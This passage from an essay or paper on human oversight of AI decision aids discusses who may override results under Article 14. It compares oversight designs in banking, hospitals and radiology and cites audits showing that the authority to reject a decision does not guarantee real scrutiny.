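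The Act doesn't say that the person who can override a result must be the one who gave the initial judgement. The bank could let MCS settle disagreements and allow the loan officer to refer a doubtful result to a senior colleague. If the loan officer could reverse any result directly, MCS's answer would only be advice, and the bank would again have an advisor design. People in the earlier experiments tended to keep their own answers too often, so the bank could lose much of any gain from MCS.

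A hybrid confirmation tree is in a better position because at least one person has always chosen the final answer. But the second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, so they aren't overseeing the AI in any ordinary sense. A hospital using this design would probably still need someone who monitors the AI and can stop it.

### Accountability and real scrutiny

There are good reasons to leave the final decision to a person even where a rule would be slightly more accurate. A patient or borrower can ask that person for an explanation and challenge it. The person may also know something that neither the AI nor the rule takes into account, such as an operation missing from the patient's record. Legal responsibility is simpler too. Rosbach and colleagues say that AI in medicine remains an aid, with the professional responsible for the diagnosis, partly because questions about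 liability for machine errors are unresolved.

The main reply is that authority to reject a decision doesn't ensure that anyone examines it. The Los Angeles court is an example that didn't involve AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough that the court should have refused them. The court granted all 92, although its staff had full legal authority to refuse requests, because they had only about four minutes to check each file.

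Adding an AI to such a process could make the problem worse if staff came to approve its recommendations as readily as they had approved the creditors' requests. It could also help, as it did for the students, by taking reviewers straight to the evidence. The outcome depends on the time and information reviewers have, and the power to override in Article 14 does not guarantee either.

The German safety net requires narrower scrutiny. Radiologists had already committed to a reading, and the alert gave them a specific place to look. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with alerts and rejected about half of the alerts, so they were not accepting them automatically. A prompt on every examination would leave much less time for each one.

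A hospital that adopts a rule, rather than whoever handles the individual case, could be accountable for the choice of rule, its cut-offs and its results over thousands of patients. That would make it easier to detect a pattern of errors that no single doctor would notice. However, someone would have to establish the right answers independently, which takes a lot of time. For the Los Angeles audit, three trained research assistants each spent an average of 14 minutes on every file, together about ten times as long as the court had spent.
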